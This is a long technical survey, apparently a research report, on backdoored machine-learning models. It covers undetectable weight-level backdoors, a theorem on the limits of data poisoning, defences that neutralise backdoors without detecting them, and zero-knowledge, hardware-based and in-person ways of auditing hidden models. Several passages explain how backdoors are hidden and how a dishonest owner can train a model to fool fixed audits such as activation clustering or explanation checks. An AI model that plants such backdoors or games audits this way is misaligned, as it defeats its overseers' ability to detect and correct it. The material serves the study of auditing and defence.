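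The hiding is *statistical*, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal the tampering reliably, but the probability of detection is not negligible. The best test can achieve an advantage of about √(m/n), up to constants and logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, the advantage is about 0.1, so an auditor shown one of the two networks at random could guess correctly which one it was about 55% of the time. That accuracy is useless for convicting a particular trainer, but the hiding is still much weaker than cryptographers normally require.

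In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) attack pre-trained image classifiers. They add a faint signal to some of the weights in the final layers and cover it with random noise. They prove that any efficient test that distinguishes this model from a *reference model*, which has the original weights plus noise but no signal, would also solve sparse PCA.

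The proof depends on accepting that reference. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training does not produce weights with added noise, so the noise itself could make an auditor suspicious. The accuracy figures also fit the theory poorly. The reference models are supposed to compute the same function as the originals, but the backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the originals. An auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could therefore tell backdoored models from reference models with an ordinary test set. This does not formally contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as networks grow without limit and guarantees little about any one network.

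Choudhary and colleagues tested backdoors in three architectures on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some of the nine combinations of architecture and dataset, but not reliably.

The attack by Eggen and colleagues strengthens an internal direction that training has already produced, such as the one a network must have to distinguish cats from dogs. They conjecture, but do not prove, that nobody can distinguish the result from natural variation between trained networks. They report that, on a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, five defences either failed or succeeded only by making the model unusable. A defence that nobody has designed yet might still work, and the conjecture is not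 based on any known hard problem.

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) examines how difficult the original attack is in practice. The team built the cosine network with standard numerical software, so the attack needs no special cryptographic tools. Their statistical tests found no difference between clean and backdoored versions. This adds little to the case for undetectability, because other tests might still find one, and most of the tests used an approximation of the distribution in the theorem. The case still rests on the link to lattice problems, which the team did not try to reproduce.

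No proof in these four papers covers a language model trained in the usual way. This is little reassurance, because there is also no proof that auditors can find backdoors in such models.

### What a poisoner cannot hide

The trainers in these papers choose random numbers or edit weights, but someone who posts poisoned text on a website can do neither. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this difference is fundamental.

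A backdoor uses a rule V to decide whether an input x is a trigger, with V(x) = 1 for triggers and 0 otherwise. The simplest rule checks for a fixed phrase, which a defender can block after seeing it once. A sophisticated attacker would want a rule with endless triggers, so that a new one is always available after the defender blocks the last. Ideally, the rule would work like a digital signature check, which the attacker can satisfy at will and nobody else can work out how to satisfy.

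Kaneko's argument that poisoning cannot install such a rule is short:

1. The attacker supplies m training examples, some with triggers and some without. The examples show the model when to misbehave, so in effect they carry the labels V(x). Nothing else in the training depends on V.
2. If the attack works, the trained model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on new inputs without one.
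3. The training procedure has then taken m labelled examples and produced something that predicts V on inputs it has never seen. In other words, it has learned V.
4. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and get a copy of the rule with the same error rates.

Conversely, if no efficient algorithm can learn V from examples, training cannot learn it either, and the backdoor will fail on new triggers. A secret key doesn't help the poisoner, because the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

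Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, giving the attacker and the defender the same number of examples. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the model had to multiply the 16 numbers by 16 secret weights, add the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. Other experiments used three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. The table shows how accurately each side told triggers from other inputs, where guessing scores 50%.

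| Trigger rule, 10,000 poisoned triggers | Attacker's model | Defender's copy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure (Hidden Killer) | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style (StyleBkd) | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics (BITE) | 90% | 88% |

The attacker and the defender succeed or fail together. With the hard rule, the attackers' models still scored 82 to 87% on their training examples, so they had memorised many of the triggers without learning the rule. An attacker could use those memorised triggers, but they are a fixed list and all appear in the training data, where an auditor with access can look for them.

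The result assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers typical of those the attacker uses. Getting them may be the hardest part. Kaneko also tested a defender who started with no triggers. This defender used Piccolo, a program that searches a model's weights for likely triggers, and labelled each candidate by watching whether the model misbehaved. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the text. With one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than a defender who had the true labels. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

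A defender who knows the rule can refuse inputs that match it, but knowing the rule doesn't remove the backdoor. An auditor also can't use the theorem to determine whether a model has a backdoor.

Kaneko's theorem is consistent with the undetectable backdoors because it does not cover the ways they enter the model. Signature checks and edited weights go straight into the network, and random-feature backdoors come from the random numbers. The theorem also does not cover training inputs that the attacker has optimised against the secret, since these can carry information that the labels alone do not. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a route the theorem does not cover, and no known poisoning attack uses such a route to gain cryptographic hardness.

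### Can a proof of training close the other routes?

A proof of training restricts exactly what Kaneko has to rule out by assumption. Combining the two gives a stronger guarantee than either alone, although this is an inference from separate results and none of these papers proves it.

| How a secret rule could reach the model | What would block it |
|---|---|
| The random numbers used in training | A seed from outside, drawn after the trainer commits to the data and procedure |
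| Direct edits to the weights | A proof of training from approved starting weights |
| A secret in the input, such as a hidden system prompt | A proof of inference that shows the verifier the whole input |
| An outside service that the model consults | A proof of inference for a model that computes everything itself |
| Training inputs optimised against a secret | Nothing in the proof itself, only conditions on the data |
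| The labels of poisoned data | Nothing, but a defender with enough triggers can learn the rule |

Goldwasser and colleagues made part of this argument in 2022. They noted that verified training would stop their white-box attack only if the verifier supplied the random numbers, the trainer proved that it had drawn them properly, or several servers, at least one of them honest, generated them jointly. They also pointed out that a client who rents computing power can prescribe the training procedure, but one who hires experts usually leaves it to them. The experts could then hide something in the architecture or the settings, which Kaneko's theorem requires to be independent of the secret.

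Ruling out the random-feature backdoors and the one by Bogdanov and colleagues may take much less computation than a full proof of training, because they alter only a layer that training never changes. If the rules require this layer to be generated from a public seed, anyone can regenerate it and compare. The owner would have to reveal only this layer's weights, which contain nothing about the data, and could keep all the trained weights secret. The network would still give nearly identical outputs for some inputs that are far apart, but the trainer would be no better at finding them than anyone else.

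Once the other routes are closed, an attacker can plant a backdoor only through the training data, and a defender can learn any backdoor that the labels can install. But the defender needs examples of triggers, which are hard to get when the model is secret. Piccolo searches the model itself for triggers, so a customer who holds only a commitment to the model cannot run it. The customer can label suspicious inputs by querying the model, but has to find those inputs some other way. Proofs of inference help a little, because a harmful reply with a valid proof is a labelled example that nobody can have forged, and victims could pool such examples after an attack. Until then, the search for triggers is up to the owner and anyone the owner allows to inspect the model.

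### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still try to use the model in a way that makes any backdoor harmless. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes any germs without anyone having to see them.

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds correctly on most inputs but fails on some. To add x and y safely, one can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. Each input on its own looks random, so it is unlikely to be one of the bad ones, even if an attacker chose x and y. Repeating this with other values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

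Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same technique to models that predict a number, when the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. Suppose the truth is the familiar score 2x₁ − x₂, and an attacker has corrupted the model at and around (1, 1). A user can recover the score at (1, 1) without querying the model there, by querying it at other points on a line through (1, 1). The model gives 5 at (3, 1) and 3 at (2, 1). The score falls by 2 with each step toward (1, 1), so it must be 1 there.

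The real method chooses the line and the two points at random, so that each point on its own has the same distribution as an ordinary input. It repeats this and takes the median of the answers. If the attacker has corrupted 1% of all inputs, at most 2% of the lines give a bad answer. With 11 lines, the median can be bad only if at least six lines give bad answers, which has a chance of less than 3 in 100 million.

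Randomised smoothing also combines many of the model's answers, but it takes them from points close to the input. An attacker who has corrupted the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of one input controls the vote there, and smoothing then correctly certifies the wrong answer as stable. In a high-dimensional space, this neighbourhood is such a small share of all inputs that the corruption hardly affects the model's measured accuracy.

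Asking about distant points makes small errors grow. In the example, the user computes 2 × 3 − 5, so if each answer may be off by 0.1, the result may be off by 0.3. With n inputs, the basic guarantee requires the model's typical error to be 20n times smaller than the error the user will accept. For a model with 1,000 inputs and a tolerance of 0.1, most answers must be accurate to within 0.000005. The attacker can still choose the result within the tolerance. An improved version removes this systematic bias and reduces the error growth from about n to about n^0.9, which only halves it for 1,000 inputs. This version also assumes that the noise in the true labels is harmless. When the true function is a polynomial of degree d, errors can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, which is more than 700 million for 100 inputs and degree 3.

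Another method produces a new model. It applies when inputs are lists of yes-or-no values, with every list equally likely, and the correct output depends mainly on a few simple combinations of those values, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender queries the suspect model to find which combinations matter, then uses fresh, trustworthy data to estimate how much each one matters. The new model takes only the list of important combinations from the old one, and a backdoor that affects few inputs can't change that list.

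All these methods depend for their security on the assumption that the true relationship between inputs and labels has the required simple form and that the attacker does not control it. The model must also be accurate on average, but the defender can check this with a modest random sample. Some assumption about the true relationship is unavoidable, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method can work for every possible relationship. If the correct label at one input were unrelated to the labels at other inputs, querying the model at those inputs would not help the defender find it.

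The linear case has no obvious practical use yet. Someone whose data are that close to linear could often fit a new linear model, although this takes at least on the order of n labelled examples and the basic method needs none. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. Nobody knows a comparable method for photographs or text, where the correct answer is not such a simple function of the input.

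Unlike almost everything else in this area, these defences need only queries, so they work just as well when the weights are secret. A customer can send the random points to the provider and combine the answers locally. A provider that suspected this might try to answer differently, but requiring a proof of inference for each query forces it to use the committed model.

### Is it easier to neutralise an attack than to notice it?

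Someone who has the weights seems able to find or remove a planted backdoor in at least some cases. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether a defender can detect manipulated inputs or mitigate their effect. In their setting the trainer is honest and defends its own model, so the results do not carry over directly to backdoors. An attacker studies the model and sends an input. A defence by detection must flag the input if the model gets it wrong. A defence by mitigation must either flag such an input or answer it correctly by other means. Neither defence is allowed to flag many ordinary inputs.

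For classification, detection and mitigation are equivalent. Given a detector, one can build a mitigator that returns the model's answer unless the detector flags the input. To build a detector from a mitigator, one compares the mitigator's answer with the model's. Each input has only one correct label, so if the mitigator is right and the two answers differ, the model is wrong.

This comparison fails for models that generate text, because a question can have many good answers and two sound models will usually give different ones. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task where a defender can mitigate an attack but not detect it. The task's questions vary in difficulty, and a correct answer to one is itself a new, harder question. A model trained on K examples can answer questions up to a certain level of difficulty. The attacker feeds the model its own answers as questions until one is too hard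 for it. Encryption keeps the defender from seeing how hard a question is, so detection fails however many extra examples the defender collects. But the defender can answer the question correctly with only about √K fresh examples, which is on the order of 100 for a model trained on 10,000.

The proof assumes three cryptographic tools: signatures that nobody can forge or alter, short zero-knowledge proofs, and a form of encryption that allows computing on encrypted data. The task is artificial, so the theorem shows that either detection or mitigation can be possible without the other, but not that this happens for jailbreaks of real language models.

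Comparing the corrected answer with the model's own may also help against backdoors, at least where the linear method applies. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, the input is worth examining. An auditor cannot search for a backdoor this way, because the two answers agree on ordinary inputs. But a customer who happens to receive a triggered input would get a safe answer and a warning, and the input could serve as one of the labelled triggers that Kaneko's defender needs.

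### A repaired model needs new proofs

When a defender builds a new model or fine-tunes the old one, the weights change, so the owner has to publish a new commitment and prove accuracy and robustness again. Customers also have to learn which commitment is current, or a provider could keep serving the backdoored version with valid proofs.

After a repair, the old proof of training no longer covers the model, because the final weights did not come from the original procedure alone. If the owner is under suspicion, customers will also want proof that the new weights came from running a stated repair procedure on the old model and committed clean data, with a random seed from outside the owner's control. Otherwise the owner could replace the old backdoor with a new one while claiming to repair the model.

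Correcting individual answers doesn't change the weights or the commitment, but the corrected answer is no longer an output of the committed model. With 11 lines and two points on each, the customer needs 22 proofs of inference and can do the rest of the arithmetic alone. If the provider corrects the answer instead, it must also prove the arithmetic, and someone else must choose the random points, because a provider who could choose them would pick ones where it had corrupted the model.

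## Can a model be inspected while its weights stay hidden?

Piccolo, the program that searched for triggers in Kaneko's experiments, reads a model's weights. Most other methods for finding a backdoor need the weights too, and some need the training data. An owner who wants to keep both secret can run such a method itself and prove the result, or let a few people or machines inspect the model under conditions that prevent leaks.

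### What inspectors need to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes four levels of access. Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each token. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights and the *activations* (the values its neurons take for a particular input), and lets the auditor fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as its training data, its source code and the company's own test results.

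*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the terms differently and counts the training data as part of white-box access. An auditor who is promised "white-box access" should therefore ask whether it includes the data, because two of the five common inspection methods need it.

*Trigger reconstruction* searches for a small change that pushes many different inputs into the same class. The backdoored classifier with weights (2, −1, −3) rejects the input (1, 1, 0) if t rises by slightly more than 1/3. To get the same result by changing only one of the other features, you would have to lower x₁ by more than 1/2 or raise x₂ by more than 1. An unusually small change is a warning sign, especially if it alters a feature that never varies in ordinary data.

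*Activation clustering* runs all the training examples with a given label through the model and sorts their activations into two groups. Poisoned examples often form a small group of their own, because the model classifies them by the trigger rather than by the features the clean examples share.

A *spectral test* finds the direction in which these activations vary most and flags the examples that are far from the average in that direction. Suppose 95 clean examples have the value 0 in that direction and five poisoned ones have the value 10. The average is 0.5, so the squared distance from the average is 0.25 for a clean example and 90.25 for a poisoned one.

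As a rough guide, spectral tests work only if the poisoned examples add more variance in some direction than the ordinary ones do. If poisoned examples make up 5% of the data, they must be about 4.5 standard deviations from the rest. If there are 250 of them among a billion documents, the distance rises to about 2,000 standard deviations. Spectral tests therefore suit small, labelled datasets much better than the text used to train language models.

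*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what a model's internal values represent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Queries can only produce examples of good or bad behaviour, but an auditor with access to the activations can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, that is stronger evidence than such examples that the chatbot will not treat the two groups differently.

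A *fine-tuning test* trains the model briefly on a few examples to see whether abilities that its developer tried to remove come back.

| Method | Access required | Could a fixed version run inside a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights and some ordinary inputs (slower versions need only queries) | Yes, for a set number of search steps |
| Activation clustering | Activations and training data | Yes, with one pass over the data and a set clustering method |
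| Spectral test | Activations and training data | Yes, and checking a direction takes less computation than finding it |
| Interpretability | Weights and activations | Only a fully specified analysis, such as one probe |
| Fine-tuning test | The ability to train the model | Yes, as a short proof of training followed by proofs of inference |

The last column is an inference from what existing systems can prove. For example, FairZK already proves a layer's spectral norm, which involves similar mathematics to a spectral test. At VeriLoRA's speed, proving a fine-tuning test of 100 updates on a 13-billion-parameter model would take about seven hours. Methods that need training data have had less attention. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) surveyed the field and found that most research concerns inference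 and little covers data preparation or training.

If a search finds a trigger, a few proofs of inference are enough to show that the trigger works, and nobody needs to know how it was found. If the search finds nothing, a proof of the search shows only that this particular search failed. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors would escape every efficient search.

### Are queries enough for an audit?

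Casper and colleagues argue that an audit with only black-box access cannot be rigorous. A model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and are likely to miss jailbreaks and backdoors. Auditors also cannot test a safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

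Auditors who have the weights can use gradients to build stronger attacks. They can also change the activations directly, which may expose a failure that is hard to trigger with any input they would think of. Casper and colleagues conclude that every audit report should state what access the auditors had, because readers need this to interpret the result.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access to the finished model. The training data, procedure or architecture alone can't show how the model behaves, since each is compatible with many different models. By querying the model, auditors can test its actual behavior without learning much about how it works, and they can use the same audit for models with different architectures. The paper accepts that auditors often need more access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues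 less than the titles suggest.

Two papers argue that access is only part of what auditors need. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that more data or computing power may make an audit possible when a company refuses to open its model. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) warns that access does not automatically produce usable evidence. It measures whether audit reports written by language models rely on internal evidence from a different case.

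How well extra queries can make up for hidden weights depends on what the auditor is looking for. In the jailbreak experiments by Hong and colleagues, access to the weights raised the best attack's success rate by only six percentage points on average, so a black-box audit would have found most of the same weaknesses. But no feasible number of queries can reveal a signature backdoor, while an auditor who reads the weights might notice the signature check.

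According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition is making companies more secretive about their data and architectures, and external researchers often have to audit models through queries alone.

### Why a fixed test falls short

A proof needs an exact statement, so somebody has to write down the whole test before the owner can run it. Investigators rarely work like this. An investigator might notice that a model gives odd answers in one language, look at which neurons respond, find that they also respond to the name of a website, and then search the training data for pages from that site. Each step depends on the result of the one before. A program can also choose its next step based on its results, but only in ways its author foresaw.

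*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes a case that shows how hard it can be to know what to ask. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". This spread emotional content, and the company's own data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. Facebook could easily have proved the value of that weight in zero knowledge, but an outsider would have had to suspect that the weight mattered before asking for the proof, whereas someone reading the code might have noticed it.

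A fixed test is also weak because a dishonest owner can train the model to pass it. An owner who knows that auditors will use activation clustering can add a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between the activations of poisoned and clean examples. The backdoor remains, but the poisoned examples no longer form a small, separate group.

A partial remedy is to keep the test secret until the owner can no longer change the model:

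1. The owner commits to the weights, and to the training data if the test will need them.
2. The auditor reveals a test that the owner has not seen, in the form of a program with all its inputs and settings.
3. The owner checks that the output will not give away more than the two sides agreed. It then runs the program and proves the result against the commitment.
4. The auditor checks the proof, and can write another test in the light of the result.

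Suppose a model fails 2% of the tests that an auditor might choose. If the auditor draws 150 of them at random after the commitment, the model has a 95% chance of failing at least one. An owner who knew the 150 tests beforehand could fix the model to pass all of them, while it still failed about 2% of the rest.

Ordering the steps this way still leaves some problems. A test is no longer fresh after it has been used, so each new version of the model needs new tests. An owner could run the program privately, dislike the result and refuse to prove it, so a refusal has to count as a failure. New inputs don't help if the owner has trained the model against the method itself, as with activation clustering. The auditor then needs a new method, which is much harder to come up with than new inputs.

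Step 3 also creates a problem for the auditor. The owner has to be able to reject programs, because a program could print the weights, and even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a secret, such as whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. But the owner could also use this power to block tests it expects the model to fail, so someone else should settle disputes.

Auditors also have to write their tests without seeing the model. Casper and colleagues mention a way to make this easier. Auditors get complete access to a mock model and mock data, develop a test on them, then submit it for the owner to run on the real model and data. A zero-knowledge proof would assure auditors that the owner ran the test on the real ones.

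### What a proved audit costs

In ZKAudit, the system from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, the model's owner makes a commitment before the test. After the owner provides a proof of training, a user sends an audit function F, and the owner publishes F(data, weights) with a proof of the result. Anyone can check a proof in about 10 milliseconds.

The researchers priced several audits of a small film recommender and an image classifier. The last column of the table is each price divided by the $1.286 an hour they paid for a cloud machine.

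| Audit | What the owner proves | Cost | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship, to within 5 percentage points | How an item ranks against 600 random samples | $0.42 | 20 minutes |
| Censorship, to within 1 point | The same, with 14,979 samples | $10.59 | 8 hours |
| Copyright | That no training image resembles a rightsholder's work | $108 | 3.5 days |
| Counterfactual | How recommendations change if the model is trained again with different inputs or settings | $8,456 | 9 months |

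The sample sizes in the first two rows correspond to 90% confidence by Hoeffding's inequality. All these costs are far below the $13 million that an average S&P 500 company pays for a financial audit, but time matters more to an investigator. An auditor who gets an answer in 20 minutes can ask several follow-up questions the same day. The owner would have to spread the proving for the counterfactual audit over hundreds of machines to answer at a similar speed.

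Activation clustering looks affordable for models of this size. The copyright audit already computes features for each of the 1,020 training images, at about ten cents an image, and clustering would need about the same computation. At that rate, a dataset of 50,000 images would cost roughly $5,000. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* lists data poisoning as an attack that ZKAudit does not prevent, although the audit function F can test for it.

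ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture, and its proofs cover only what the owner supplies. An auditor of a social network, for instance, also needs evidence that the posts and user histories in the test are real.

### Auditing a single decision afterwards

Organisations sometimes train a model together without being allowed to see each other's data, as when banks build a joint credit model. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, a system for auditing such models. Arc uses *secure multiparty computation*, in which several servers compute on random-looking shares of the data. This extends the two-party method in SecureCROWN.

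Multiparty computation by itself does not stop a bank from training on one dataset and submitting a cleaner one to the audit. Arc prevents this by giving each customer a 720-byte receipt with their decision. The receipt contains commitments to the training data, the model, the input and the answer, along with signatures. If the customer later asks for an audit, the banks and the model's owner must resubmit their data and weights, and the servers check them against the receipt.

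The check resembles the last step of the sumcheck protocol. With the weights (2, −1), it works like this:

1. At training time, the owner commits to the polynomial g(z) = 2z − z², which has the weights as its coefficients.
2. At the audit, the owner submits its weights as shares, and the servers then pick a random number, say 5.
3. The servers compute 2 × 5 − 1 × 25 = −15 from the shares.
4. The owner proves that the committed polynomial also has the value −15 at 5.

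If the owner submitted (2, 0) instead, the servers would compute 10, and the owner could not prove that value against the commitment. The real protocol hides the result with a random mask and uses numbers so large that different weights have almost no chance of giving the same value.

Arc's checks take very little time compared with the multiparty computation. In one experiment, three servers that followed the protocol and shared a fast local network fine-tuned a language model with 85 million parameters on 2,500 examples. The computation took 5.4 days, and the checks added 11 minutes. Lycklama and colleagues did not try to train this model with distant servers that might cheat, because existing methods cannot handle that.

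Arc can use randomised smoothing to test whether a decision is locally robust, and can estimate which features of the input mattered most. It can also trace a suspicious answer back to the data. To do this, the servers briefly train the model to forget one contributor's records. If the suspicious answer weakens or disappears, those records probably caused it. This avoids part of the problem with fixed tests, because the investigation starts from a real failure that nobody had to predict. But somebody has to notice the failure first, and a backdoor's victims may never learn that a trigger was involved.

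Customers can audit only decisions they received, and they have to choose from a list of approved audit functions. Without these limits, someone could use audits to extract the model or the training data. The protocol identifies any party that disrupts an audit, so a bank can't secretly sabotage one.

### Is a proved explanation a faithful one?

A bank that rejects a loan application has an incentive to give an explanation that sounds harmless, particularly if the true one would help the applicant sue for discrimination. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) lets the bank prove that it computed its explanation by an agreed method, from the same hidden model that made the decision.

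The method, LIME, approximates the model near one input with a linear formula. It creates many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits the formula to the outputs. The features with the largest coefficients are the explanation.

A bank could choose the altered copies to get the explanation it wants. To prevent this, the bank commits to a random number, the customer then sends another, and the sum of the two determines the copies, so neither side can control the result. The bank also supplies its linear formula with a lower bound on the error of any such formula. If the formula's error is close to that bound, it must be nearly the best, so the bank doesn't have to prove how it found the formula.

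Yadav and colleagues tested this on small networks with two layers of 16 neurons, trained on standard income and credit data. With 300 altered copies per explanation, each proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 KB.

The proof shows that the bank followed LIME, but LIME's explanation can still mislead. Suppose the model accepts applicants when 2x₁ − x₂ is positive, but rejects anyone whose t is above 0.5. For an applicant with x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 1 and t = 0, LIME might try copies in which each value changes by up to 0.2. In all of them t stays below 0.5, so the explanation mentions only x₁ and x₂. If the same applicant has t = 1, the model rejects them and every copy, since t never falls below 0.8, which leaves no differences for LIME's linear formula to fit. In both cases the bank can produce a valid proof, and the customer does not learn that the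 decision depended on t.

A variant called BorderLIME handles the second case. It moves away from the input in several directions until the model's answer changes, and explains the model there. In the example, it could reach the point where t drops to 0.5, where the explanation would show how much t matters. Proving such an explanation took 4.85 minutes instead of 1.17.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge a more serious problem, that a bank can train a model to make biased decisions but give innocent explanations. They suggest a proof of training to address this. The verifier would also have to approve the training loss, because the bank would create such a model by adding a term to that loss. A customer could also ask for evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model. In their experiments, Yadav and colleagues measured how often the linear formula and the model agreed on 1,000 nearby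 points. A bank could prove that figure along with the explanation, but the additional model runs inside the proof would number more than three times those needed for the explanation alone.

### Letting people or machines look inside

Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust of any method, but they are among the slowest. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends them for occasional audits where the parties trust only cryptography and want evidence that anyone can check again later. It recommends hardware-based methods instead if the parties are willing to trust the hardware.

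Multiparty computation can protect the auditor's test as well as the owner's model, since both can enter the computation as secret shares. But the servers have to exchange large amounts of data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* estimates that training an eight-layer image network this way, with protection against cheating servers, might require sending five petabytes, at a cost of $450,000.

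*Attested hardware* avoids most of this overhead. Some processors can run a program in a protected area whose memory not even the machine's owner can read. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer. This signature, called the attestation, lets a remote auditor confirm which program and model are running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes audits that run safety benchmarks inside such hardware, so that outsiders don't have to trust the people or computers running the test. In April 2026, that paper described zero-knowledge proofs as still impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters. FlashProve has since proved replies from a much larger model, but an inspection may need thousands of model runs, and attested hardware can do those at close to normal speed.

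The security of trusted hardware depends on the manufacturer, which designs the chip and manages the keys. Attackers can deduce secrets from timing, power consumption or patterns of memory access. They can also attach a device between the processor and its memory, or disturb the voltage to make the chip skip a check. The worst outcome is a stolen signing key, because the thief can then produce valid attestations for software that never ran.

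Many of these attacks require physical access to the machine, and in an audit the machine often belongs to the company under suspicion. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and may need enclosures that at least record tampering. Current systems also can't handle the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. Keeping the machine in a neutral data centre would reduce the risk of physical attacks, but the model's owner would then have to trust whoever runs the data centre.

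An *air-gapped facility* has no network connection to the outside. Auditors travel there, leave their own devices at the door and work with the full model. Casper and colleagues mention a similar practice at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. In an air-gapped facility, auditors can follow any clue without having each test approved in advance, but the model's owner has to trust them not to disclose secrets they remember.

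Companies can also let independent evaluators work inside their offices for months. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to doing this, and OpenAI pledged to match it. These evaluators can watch training, talk to engineers and read internal test results, so they might notice something like Facebook's emoji weight without knowing to ask about it. But they depend on the company for access and may find it harder to stay critical of people they see every day.

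Both arrangements create a risk of leaks, but companies already run that risk with their own staff. Casper and colleagues suggest that employees may pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly hire researchers from their competitors. They recommend borrowing safeguards from financial auditing, which relies on confidentiality contracts, common professional standards and laws against conflicts of interest.

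| Route | Whom the parties have to trust | Room to follow up on results |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, if the proof system is sound | New tests one at a time, each with a wait for the proof |
| Multiparty computation | At least one server, or a majority in faster versions | New tests if all the parties agree to take part, but slow |
| Attested hardware | The chip's manufacturer, and whoever has physical access | Quick new tests, with limits on what may leave the hardware |
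| Air-gapped facility | The auditors to keep secrets, the owner to supply the real model, and the public to believe the auditors' report | Free exploration during the visit |
| Embedded evaluators | The same, and the company not to steer them away from problems | Free exploration over months, including of the training process |

In the last two rows, a commitment can remove the need to trust that the owner hasn't prepared a special model for the auditors' visit. Inside the facility, the owner can give the auditors the random number used to make its public commitment, and they can recompute the commitment from the weights in front of them. If the result matches, they know they have the committed model, and their report can name the commitment so that customers can check replies against it. Customers still have to trust the auditors' findings. The report covers only that set of weights, so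 a company that updates its model every month would have to bring the auditors back each time or keep them there.

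## Can poisoned updates be filtered out when every participant's update is hidden?

In *federated learning*, many participants, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model while keeping their data to themselves, so even the organisation that runs the training cannot search the data. In each round, a server sends the current model to some of the participants. They train it briefly on their own data and return an *update*, a list of changes to the weights. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts the next round.

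Attackers can sometimes reconstruct private training examples from a participant's update, so many systems use *secure aggregation*, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. This also hides poisoned updates. A malicious participant has more power than someone who slips documents into a company's training data, because it can skip the training and choose the update's values directly.

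### How the masks cancel

Suppose participants A, B and C have the updates 3, 5 and 4, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 40 for A and B, 17 for A and C, and 88 for B and C. One member of each pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Participant | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +40 + 17 | 60 |
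| B | 5 | −40 + 88 | 53 |
| C | 4 | −17 − 88 | 99 |

Each number in the last column looks random on its own. The numbers add up to 212, which wraps around to 12, the sum of the updates. Real updates contain thousands or millions of numbers, and the participants mask each one.

If C loses its connection before sending anything, its masks stay in the other two numbers and would ruin the round. To prevent this, participants share pieces of their secrets with each other beforehand, so that those who remain can help the server remove the masks.

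This protocol does not limit what A can send. If A submits 43 instead of 3, the sum becomes 52, and the server cannot detect the error. As *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) points out, secure aggregation protects confidentiality but does not defend against malformed or adversarial updates.

### Filters that need to see the updates

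Suppose five participants each send one number: 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −50. The last comes from an attacker and drags the average down to −9.2. If the server can see the numbers, it can use a *robust aggregation rule* instead of the average:

- The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value for each weight, which is 1.0 here.
- The *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 0.93.
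- *Krum* measures the distances between updates and picks the one that is closest to its nearest neighbours. Here it picks 1.1, which is only 0.1 away from both 1.0 and 1.2.

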